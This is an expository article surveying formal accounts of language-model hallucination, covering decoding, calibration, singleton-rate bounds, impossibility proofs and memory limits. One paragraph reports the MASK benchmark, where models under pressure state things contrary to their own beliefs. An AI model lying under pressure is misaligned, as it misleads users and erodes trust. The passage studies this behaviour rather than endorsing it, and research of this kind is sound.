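# Formal accounts of when language models fabricate, and why high-stakes fields have few

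## What fabrication is and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models and answer a question by predicting what an answer would look like. Sometimes the prediction reads well but is false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, telling it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

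The request allowed the model not to answer, but it gave a date all three times. Each reply looks like a fact from a reference book when read on its own.

### What counts as fabrication

Fabrication, which most researchers call hallucination, is plausible false content that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes garbled sentences, which mislead nobody, and short stories that the user asked for. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with an invented story, without intending to deceive.

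Three other failures look much like fabrication. One is an error that the model copies from its training text. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched public collections of training text for the origins of false statements that models had made. They found that the names of non-existent software packages, which seem invented, often appeared in the training text exactly as the model gave them. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues reserve "fabrication" for cases where the training text held neither the correct fact nor the false one. The definition above is wider and includes the senators' colleges, but it excludes the copied package names because the fault lies with the source. A user cannot tell a copied error from a fabricated one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in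 their mathematics by assuming that the training text contains no errors, so any falsehood the model produces cannot be a copy.

A model can also contradict a document the user has supplied. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher grading summaries would mark this wrong because it departs from the passage, but one grading general knowledge would mark it right. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be explicit. They define an output as hallucinated if at least one claim in it is false relative to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or the real world, under a stated rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. For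 a birthday, the reference is the real world. An error there is harder to catch than a bad summary because the person who asked usually has nothing at hand to check the answer against.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to make the receiver believe it. The test first puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. To establish what the model believes, it then asks about the same matter three times without pressure, checks that the answers agree, and compares them with the earlier statement. The birthday replies are not lies by this procedure, because three neutral questions produced three different dates, so the model would count as having no belief for a statement to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be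 more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60), which suggests that making models more accurate does not automatically make them lie less.

### How a model generates text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe generation as a loop. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

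$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text as input. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose only three tokens could follow the birthday question: "03", "15", and "I", which would begin "I don't know".

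| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "03" | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "15" | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "I" | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Here it picks "03", and it would do so every time it was given the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one reply in eleven would begin with "I". The last column shows the effect of temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, while values below 1 sharpen it until, near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that in practice large models mostly sample, because greedy text is generic and repetitive. The three different birthdays are consistent with draws from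 a rather flat distribution over dates.

The 66.5% is the probability that the model writes "03" next, which may have little to do with the chance that Kalai was born on the third of some month.

The decoding rule can also determine whether the model answers at all. If the logits were instead 2.0 for "I" and 1.5 each for "03" and "15", greedy decoding would abstain every time. Sampling from the same network would produce a date in about 55% of replies, because the two dates have a higher combined probability than the abstention.

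Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Once "03" is in the text, the model computes the next distribution with "03" as a given, so a hyphen and a month follow naturally and "I don't know" would be an odd continuation. The loop never deletes a token, but later tokens can correct earlier ones if the model has room to write. Models that reason before giving a final answer take advantage of this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary, it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, first spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1.

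### Inside the network

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing logits lies a stack of layers. At each token's position the network maintains a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, small components that bring in information from earlier positions: in the birthday question, they can carry something about the name "Kalai" to the place where the reply begins. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after layer $\ell$ is

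$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

and the logits come from the final state by a rescaling and one matrix multiplication.

The logits at a given step depend only on the final vector, so whatever favours a date over an abstention must be present in that vector. Because the layers contribute by addition, a researcher looking for the origin of a fabrication can remove or replace a single contribution, let the rest of the calculation run, and see whether a different token gets the highest logit. This tests whether the contribution caused the output, which can't be established by reading the numbers alone.

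### Training, calibration and abstention

Training sets the weights that all these calculations use. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text and receives a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also on human preferences between responses and on problems with checkable answers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

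The two differ in calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model states or implies match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard analogy of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. They also reproduce measurements OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

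Good calibration does not prevent fabrication. A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365, but if it answers by sampling a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about rare facts builds on this case. To avoid the error, the model would need some way to turn its flat distribution into a reply other than a date.

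The reply "I don't know" is an abstention, a response that declines to answer. It has no special status in the basic design of a language model. It is a string of tokens, and its first token competes for probability with the first tokens of all the possible dates. Ravichander and colleagues tested abstention by asking models for accounts of events that could not have happened, such as a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. On tasks of this sort, where the right response was to decline, even the best of their 14 models answered 29% of the time. Those models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so the figure is historical. A low rate of fabrication does not by itself make a model good, because a model that always abstained would never fabricate but would be useless. How willing a model is to abstain depends heavily on how its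 developers score it.

### What it means to ask when a model fabricates

Whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models is an open question, as *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) acknowledges. The paper therefore defines deception functionally, as research on animal behaviour does, by a signal's effects rather than the sender's purposes. We can define a model's "decision" to answer the same way. A model decides to answer if its computation on a given prompt leads to tokens that begin an answer rather than tokens that begin an abstention. An internal state takes part in the decision if changing that state would change the outcome. When tokens are sampled, the decision is partly random, so we can give only the probability of each outcome for a prompt.

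On this reading, "when does a model fabricate?" can mean several different questions. One is how often it fabricates, such as how many of ten thousand birthday questions get a false date. A formula could give that number exactly without identifying which questions the model gets wrong. Another is under what condition the model answers. In the three-token example with greedy decoding, it answers when some date has a higher logit than "I". An account at another level might state the condition in terms of the reward that training attached to guessing. A third is where the outcome becomes fixed, meaning at which token, layer or attention head. Someone might locate that point precisely in one model without knowing how often the model errs.

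It can also be a request for a forecast of how likely a particular reply to a particular question is to be false. A doctor or a lawyer with one reply on the screen is asking for this forecast. A forecast does not require an explanation. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday three times and checking whether the dates agree is a crude but decent forecasting method, and it involves no theory of why the dates are wrong. Similarly, a correct theory of why models fabricate may not yield a forecast for any particular reply. The formal accounts of fabrication differ considerably in which of the four questions they answer.

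## The statistical view: rare facts set the rate of fabrication

The statistical account treats a model as a probability distribution over possible texts and derives a minimum rate of fabrication from a count of rare facts in the training data. The calculation does not involve layers, attention heads, or the fact that the model writes one token at a time.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They start from a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because it had good reviews. People write many such sentences, so a program that predicts text well has to treat them as likely. If the program generates one of its own, with a new name, dish and place, the result will almost certainly be false, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

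The theorem covers only facts like these, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary because no rule connects one with another. Knowing what a thousand people had for lunch does not reveal what the next person had. A model can get a systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, right without having seen it, by learning how numbers work.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can abstain. Three of its four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

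### Using a generator as a classifier

Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Take any statement, compute the probability that the model would generate it, and label the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. Now test this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn at random. Nobody has to run the test, which is only a device for the proof. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, the threshold is $1/|E|$, and Theorem 1 states that

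$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in the source of the training text.

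The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are falsehoods that it labels valid. Each falsehood makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so these falsehoods add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Below the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Their total probability in the source of the training text, which by assumption contains no falsehoods, is twice their weight in the test. The total probability that the model puts below the threshold differs from this by $\delta$. Very little of it, at most $|V|/|E|$, can go to valid statements, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest has to go to falsehoods.

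The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining should make it small. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 70% of the source text but only 60% of what the model generates. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, and rescaling the rest to fit, would lower the training penalty. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the penalty, no such improvement remains, so its $\delta$ is close to zero. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides related experimental support, finding that base models answering open questions were well calibrated even when answers were grouped by meaning, regardless of wording. Reinforcement learning on instructions systematically broke this calibration.

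### The birthday example, worked through

Theorem 2 extends the result to questions. It has the same form, but the ratio is now the number of valid replies to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364 and the threshold is 1/364.

Suppose users ask about 1,000 people equally often, and the training text includes the birthdays of 800. A calibrated base model gives the right date for those 800 and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, the classifier rejects every date for the 200, including the right ones. It misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 true statements and none of the false ones, so its error rate is 10% on a test that is half true and half false. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 2/364,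 or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, only slightly above the bound.

If the model instead replies "I don't know" about the 200 people, it never fabricates. The classifier still rejects their true dates, so the misclassification rate remains 10%. But all the model's replies are now above the threshold, while only 80% of the probability is above it in the source of the training text, where the 200 people do have birthdays. The difference makes $\delta$ 20%, and the bound drops below zero.

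Calibration here therefore means that the model's output matches the text it was trained on. The model that admits ignorance about 200 people is the worse calibrated of the two in this sense, though it is better calibrated in the everyday sense. For the same reason, putting more "I don't know" into the training text would not solve the problem. If writers say they don't know in 30% of the passages about people of a certain kind, a calibrated model asked about such a person it has never seen will say so 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%. The 30% reflects how often the writers lacked the answer, which is unrelated to what the model has learned.

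### Estimating what the training text lacks

The example takes it as given that 200 people are missing. Nobody has a list of the facts that a body of text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to use the text itself to estimate how often future mentions will concern such facts, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a sample contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of three other people's. If any one mention is removed, the remaining nine still include the same person, unless it was one of the three people who appear only once. The removed mention represents the next one to arrive, so about 30% of future mentions should concern somebody new.

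This probability of meeting something new is the missing mass. If fact $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the sample has $N$ items, the expected missing mass is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$, while the expected share of items that appear exactly once is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. The two differ by at most $1/N$. The share of items that appear exactly once is the singleton rate, written sr. (Kalai and Vempala call such facts "monofacts".) Theorem 3 uses it to replace the misclassification rate, which is hard to observe, with something that anyone who has the training data can count. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

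$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, rests on one observation. Training cannot depend on an answer that the training text never contained, so one may imagine chance choosing the missing answers after training is over. On those questions the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. It misclassifies half, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 turns that half back into the whole missing mass.

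The supplement also proves a bound in the other direction. Some calibrated model has an error rate of at most the singleton rate, minus a small correction, plus $13/\sqrt{N}$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the two bounds are as follows.

| Training examples ($N$) | Finite-sample term | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
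| 10,000 | 0.903 | no information | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The lower bound first rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. The finite-sample term is negligible at the scale of modern pretraining, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a laboratory experiment with 10,000 examples. Kalai and Vempala's original bound had a much smaller finite-sample term, $7/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.07 at 10,000 examples. But at the same 99% confidence, it also subtracted 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. It was therefore informative only for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

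Singletons, the facts that appear only once in training, matter in Theorem 3 because they indicate how many facts are missing. The theorem does not claim that models fabricate about the singletons themselves. The model in the upper bound memorises every answer that appears even once and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen.

### Tests of the prediction

Developers rarely release the training data of commercial models, so researchers have mostly tested the theorem on models they trained themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained bigram models, which predict each token from the one before, on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, fabrication rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem allows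 a miscalibrated model to fabricate at less than the singleton rate. Fabrication also increased with the singleton rate in T5 and GPT-2, older transformer models that they fine-tuned on invented biographies. The size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the theorem only as a qualitative guide. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, reviewed the paper for the journal.

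They also tested the other half of the theorem, which allows fabrication to fall if miscalibration rises. Late in the training of a small T5 model, with a singleton rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Miscalibration rose, fabrication fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions held steady. In GPT-2, however, late repetition increased fabrication, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of fabrication but a model can still fabricate more than the minimum.

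Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, went further and proved that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the only models that never fabricate are those that keep to statements from their training data. A model that gives any probability to other statements almost certainly fabricates at some rate. If it spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods, because they far outnumber truths. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, it has no basis for choosing the true ones.

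That proof, like the 2024 theorem, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but doubtful for chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model could hardly ever make a discovery, since a discovery is a true statement missing from the training data. They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons in the training data, which they defined more loosely than the theorem does, as examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. Training on more singletons led to more correct formulas for materials added to the database after the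 training snapshot. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, correct and fabricated formulas increased together. Repeating the training data three or five times raised the calibration error and removed the link between singletons and discoveries.

The singleton rate therefore governs how much unseen material a calibrated model generates, while the share of that material that is false depends on the subject. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if each plausible candidate has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, the expected number of discoveries (true unseen statements) per fabrication lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. At a probability of one half, the model is expected to produce one fabrication for each discovery. For a birthday the probability is 1/365, so nearly everything the model adds is false.

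### The puzzle of invented references

Models have fabricated references at rates of 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how researchers asked, according to the studies surveyed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). The theorem gives no reason to expect many invented references, because few references to articles and books should be singletons. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on an institutional web page and in several indexes.

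Kalai and Vempala raised this difficulty themselves in 2024 and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. The *Nature* article attributes it to poor model fit, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. A version of Theorem 2 covers this case by replacing the misclassification rate with the lowest rate that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" comes more than two words before the ending. If "he" and "she" are equally common, the model errs at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

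The evidence on references broadly fits this explanation. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 had to list computer science papers in a fixed format that did not let it abstain. Accuracy rose strongly with the number of citations, and the model recalled references almost word for word only above about 1,000 citations. The main problem is therefore works cited dozens or hundreds of times, rather than the most famous ones. These works are certainly not singletons, and the idealised model in Theorem 3 would have memorised them at first sight. Studies of general knowledge have found a similar relationship. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy on questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject.

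A real network seems to need many repetitions of a fact where the theorem's ideal learner needs one. If so, the singleton rate understates fabrication, which is consistent with a lower bound but makes it a poor estimate of the actual rate. The lowest error that a large network could achieve on references is a well-defined number, but Kalai and colleagues calculate such a number only for the trigram example. Until somebody measures it for a large model, almost any excess of fabrication over the singleton rate could be attributed to "poor fit".

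### Why fabrication is not thereby inevitable

The 2024 paper's result applies to calibrated language models, which in practice means base models, though its title sounds as if it covers all language models. In instruction-tuned models $\delta$ may be large, and unless someone measures it, the theorem gives no minimum rate of fabrication for them. Kalai and colleagues accept this and conclude that a well-aligned model, since it should not fabricate, should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

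In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a model that never fabricates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's result, because the database only repeats what it contains and arithmetic is systematic. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that training after pretraining could in principle eliminate fabrication. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to tests that reward guessing, which is a separate argument about incentives. Other researchers reject the conclusion that fabrication is avoidable and derive unavoidable errors from the limits of computation and memory, without assuming calibration.

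Even for base models, the theorem gives only an average rate. It treats each reply as a whole, so it cannot identify the point at which an answer goes wrong. Kalai and colleagues defend this choice in the preprint, arguing that a model's writing one token at a time matters no more statistically than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

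## The impossibility view: some fabrication cannot be avoided

Kalai and colleagues' database-and-calculator model never fabricates because it attempts so little. Impossibility proofs assume a model that must do more, such as answer any question or produce every true sentence.

### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes in any string and always finishes with an output. They represent the truth as another function, $f$, which assigns exactly one correct output to each input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input on which its output differs from $f$. This definition covers much more than fabrication, since it also counts a wrong sum and, strictly speaking, the answer "I don't know".

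The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts with a table that has a row for each stage of each model's training and a column for each possible question. In this small example, every answer is a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
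| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The truth in the last row comes from adding 1 to each number on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down an endless list. Every model errs infinitely often if the truth for each question n differs from the answers of models 1 to n. The last row already meets this condition, since 3 differs from 7 and 2 on question 2, and 7 differs from 1, 9 and 6 on question 3. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, and model 2 on every question from the second onwards.

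Xu and colleagues conclude that for any list of models that a program could write out, there is a computable function defining the correct answers that every model on the list gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, however long it is trained. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, which includes all existing models. The training stages of a single model also form a list, so the result applies to any individual model, with a function constructed for that model. The result still holds when larger models or models with longer chains of reasoning are added to a list.

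The argument's weakness is that the proof waits until the models have answered, then picks a truth that contradicts them. Nothing suggests that people's birthdays are arranged this way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, consider the result easy to prove for a similar reason. A model that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s obviously can't know the next digit if either is allowed.

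A model can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first ten questions and wrong on all the others errs on infinitely many questions, but users meet an error only once in 1,024 attempts on average. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They also prove that for any truth, including that one, and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data brings the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that when fabrication is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, since the diagonal argument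 can't explain it.

Their proof relies on a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for any other question. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything users ask. With a 27-character alphabet, an error target of 1%, and questions that almost never exceed 20 characters, their formula requires about $10^{34}$ examples. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the number of examples without assumptions about natural language. The reply therefore shows that the diagonal argument does not explain everyday fabrication, but it gives no assurance about real models, whose training data leave out many facts, as the singleton rate indicates.

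### Retrieval as an oracle

Xu and colleagues exempt models that consult outside sources, because such models receive information about the truth beyond their training examples. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing retrieval as an "absolute escape". It models a system that looks up documents before answering as an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can query an outside source and get the answer in a single step.

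The proof in the preprint of the same title, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), defines truth as whatever the oracle returns. A model without the oracle fails on a question about its own output, because the oracle answers that the output is wrong. A model with the oracle copies its answer and is never wrong, but this result holds by definition, since the proof assumes a source that is always right, always covers the question, and is always copied faithfully.

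Their own experiment did not meet those conditions. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a collection of invented scientific facts to look up, such as a fictional element that superconducts at room temperature. It answered about 98.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. When they corrupted 15% of the collection, accuracy fell to 76.5%. Legal research tools built on retrieval have likewise given false answers.

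A language model combined with a search engine over a fixed database is still an ordinary program, so it is one more row in the table and the diagonal argument applies to it. Retrieval is worth using because the database contains true answers that the model lacks, which reduces fabrication, but the combined system is still subject to the limits of computation.

### Avoiding falsehood at the price of coverage

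Another line of work requires only that a program produce new, valid statements of its own choosing, not that it answer every question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", here any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the program knows. The opponent then reveals the strings of that language one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the program must produce a string it has not yet been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces are valid. If valid strings represent true statements, an invalid string represents a fabrication.

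Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how it works. The algorithm keeps candidates that fit all the examples so far and arranges them in a chain, each contained in the one before. It then takes a string from a candidate far along the chain. Eventually the true language enters the chain permanently, and it contains every later candidate, so strings from those candidates are valid. The algorithm can therefore generate valid strings without identifying the true language.

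This caution reduces coverage. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the candidates are "everything from 0 up", "everything from −1 up", "everything from −2 up" and so on, along with "all whole numbers, with no lowest". The program has seen 3, −5 and 12. Positive numbers are safe whichever candidate is true, but −6 is invalid if −5 is the lowest valid number, and no later example would reveal the mistake because all the examples are valid. No finite set of examples can show whether there is a lowest number. If there isn't one, a program that never outputs a number below its lowest example always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

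Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They call a generator consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero as the training data grow. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string goes to one. They show that no generator that writes one token at a time can have both properties when no program can identify the true language among the candidates from valid examples alone. If a generator had both, its possible outputs would match the unseen part of the true language exactly, so a program could eventually identify the language by checking those outputs against the candidates. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that this identification is impossible for most interesting lists of candidates.

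Adding examples labelled as invalid removes the conflict for every countable list. In the number game, such examples would eventually show that −6 is invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that human feedback after pretraining can reduce fabrication without making a model repetitive.

Complete coverage is a severe requirement, and later work measures partial coverage by density. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) studies what share of the true language a program generates in the long run, with the language's strings listed in a fixed order. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable list of languages, a program can stop making errors and still reach a density of one half. A higher guarantee is impossible because the opponent can present the other half as examples, which the program is not allowed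 to repeat. The conflict between avoiding errors and covering the language returns when coverage is measured within stretches of the ordering instead of as an average from the start.

All these results require errors to stop eventually. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let errors continue forever at a limited rate $\beta$, the long-run share of steps with an invalid output. Allowing these errors helps only with uncountable collections of candidate languages, since the original algorithm already handles countable ones. In their first example, the strings sit in pools on a branching tree, with one string at the root, two in each pool at the next level, three at the next, and so on. A language consists of all the pools along one endless path. A single example from a pool shows that the whole pool is valid, so the program can output strings from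 it until the opponent has used them up. Then the program must guess the next branch, and the opponent can always take the other one.

The errors never stop, but they become rarer because the pools keep growing. After 5,050 examples the opponent has used up at most 100 pools, so the program has made at most 100 errors, or 2%. After 500,500 examples the limit is 1,000 errors, or 0.2%, and in the long run the rate falls to zero. For every $\beta$ above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues also construct a collection that a program can generate with an error rate of $\beta$ but no lower. Tolerating errors does not always improve coverage. For one collection that a program can generate with finitely many errors, density stays at zero at any error rate.

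### Why scarce memory produces false positives

In the generation game, the program has to go beyond its examples. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes that difficulty by assuming that there are finitely many facts, that the model has seen all of them in training, and that every other statement is false. The model only has to recognise the facts, but the paper shows that it will still make mistakes if its memory is limited.

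They treat this as membership testing, a problem known from the design of databases. Out of a huge universe of plausible statements, chance selects a few as facts, so there is no pattern to learn. Training stores some information about them. Afterwards the model gives any statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. If $\mu_K$ is the distribution of scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on falsehoods, the memory required per fact, in bits, is at least

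$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)} .$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two distributions become easier to tell apart. The theorem is a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the memory needed to achieve a given level of error. It holds in the limit as the share of the universe made up of facts approaches zero.

Guo and Li then find the scores that minimize a logarithmic penalty, like the one in pretraining, for a fixed amount of memory. The penalty is $-\ln x$ for a fact with score $x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$ for a falsehood with score $x$. The only solution gives all facts the same score, gives a fraction $q$ of the falsehoods that score too, and gives the remaining falsehoods 0. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact, so with $b$ bits per fact, $q = 2^{-b}$.

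Suppose a model must recognise the 1,000 telephone numbers in use among 10 million possible seven-digit numbers. Each bit the model stores per fact in effect gives it one yes-or-no test that all 1,000 pass and half the unused numbers fail.

| Memory per fact | Numbers in use that pass | Unused numbers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1,000 | about 625,000 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 | about 39,000 |
| 12 bits | 1,000 | about 2,400 |

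Storing the list exactly would take about 14.7 bits per number. With only 8, the model could store a little under 600 numbers exactly and omit the others. It could not then distinguish the omitted numbers from nearly 10 million unused ones, so it would have to give them all the same score. If facts and falsehoods carry equal weight in the penalty, the best such score is about 30%, and the average penalties on facts and falsehoods add up to 0.86. If the model instead treats 39,000 unused numbers as listed, the best score for every number it treats this way is 99.6%, and the penalties add up to 0.026. This total is lower because few falsehoods incur the large penalty for a confident error, whereas omitting numbers worsens the scores for every omitted fact and every falsehood.

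The high confidence depends on the equal weighting. If training gave each of the 10 million numbers the same weight, the best score for those that pass would be 2.5%, because only 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 that pass are in use. But the facts and the passing falsehoods would still get the same score, so no threshold could separate them.

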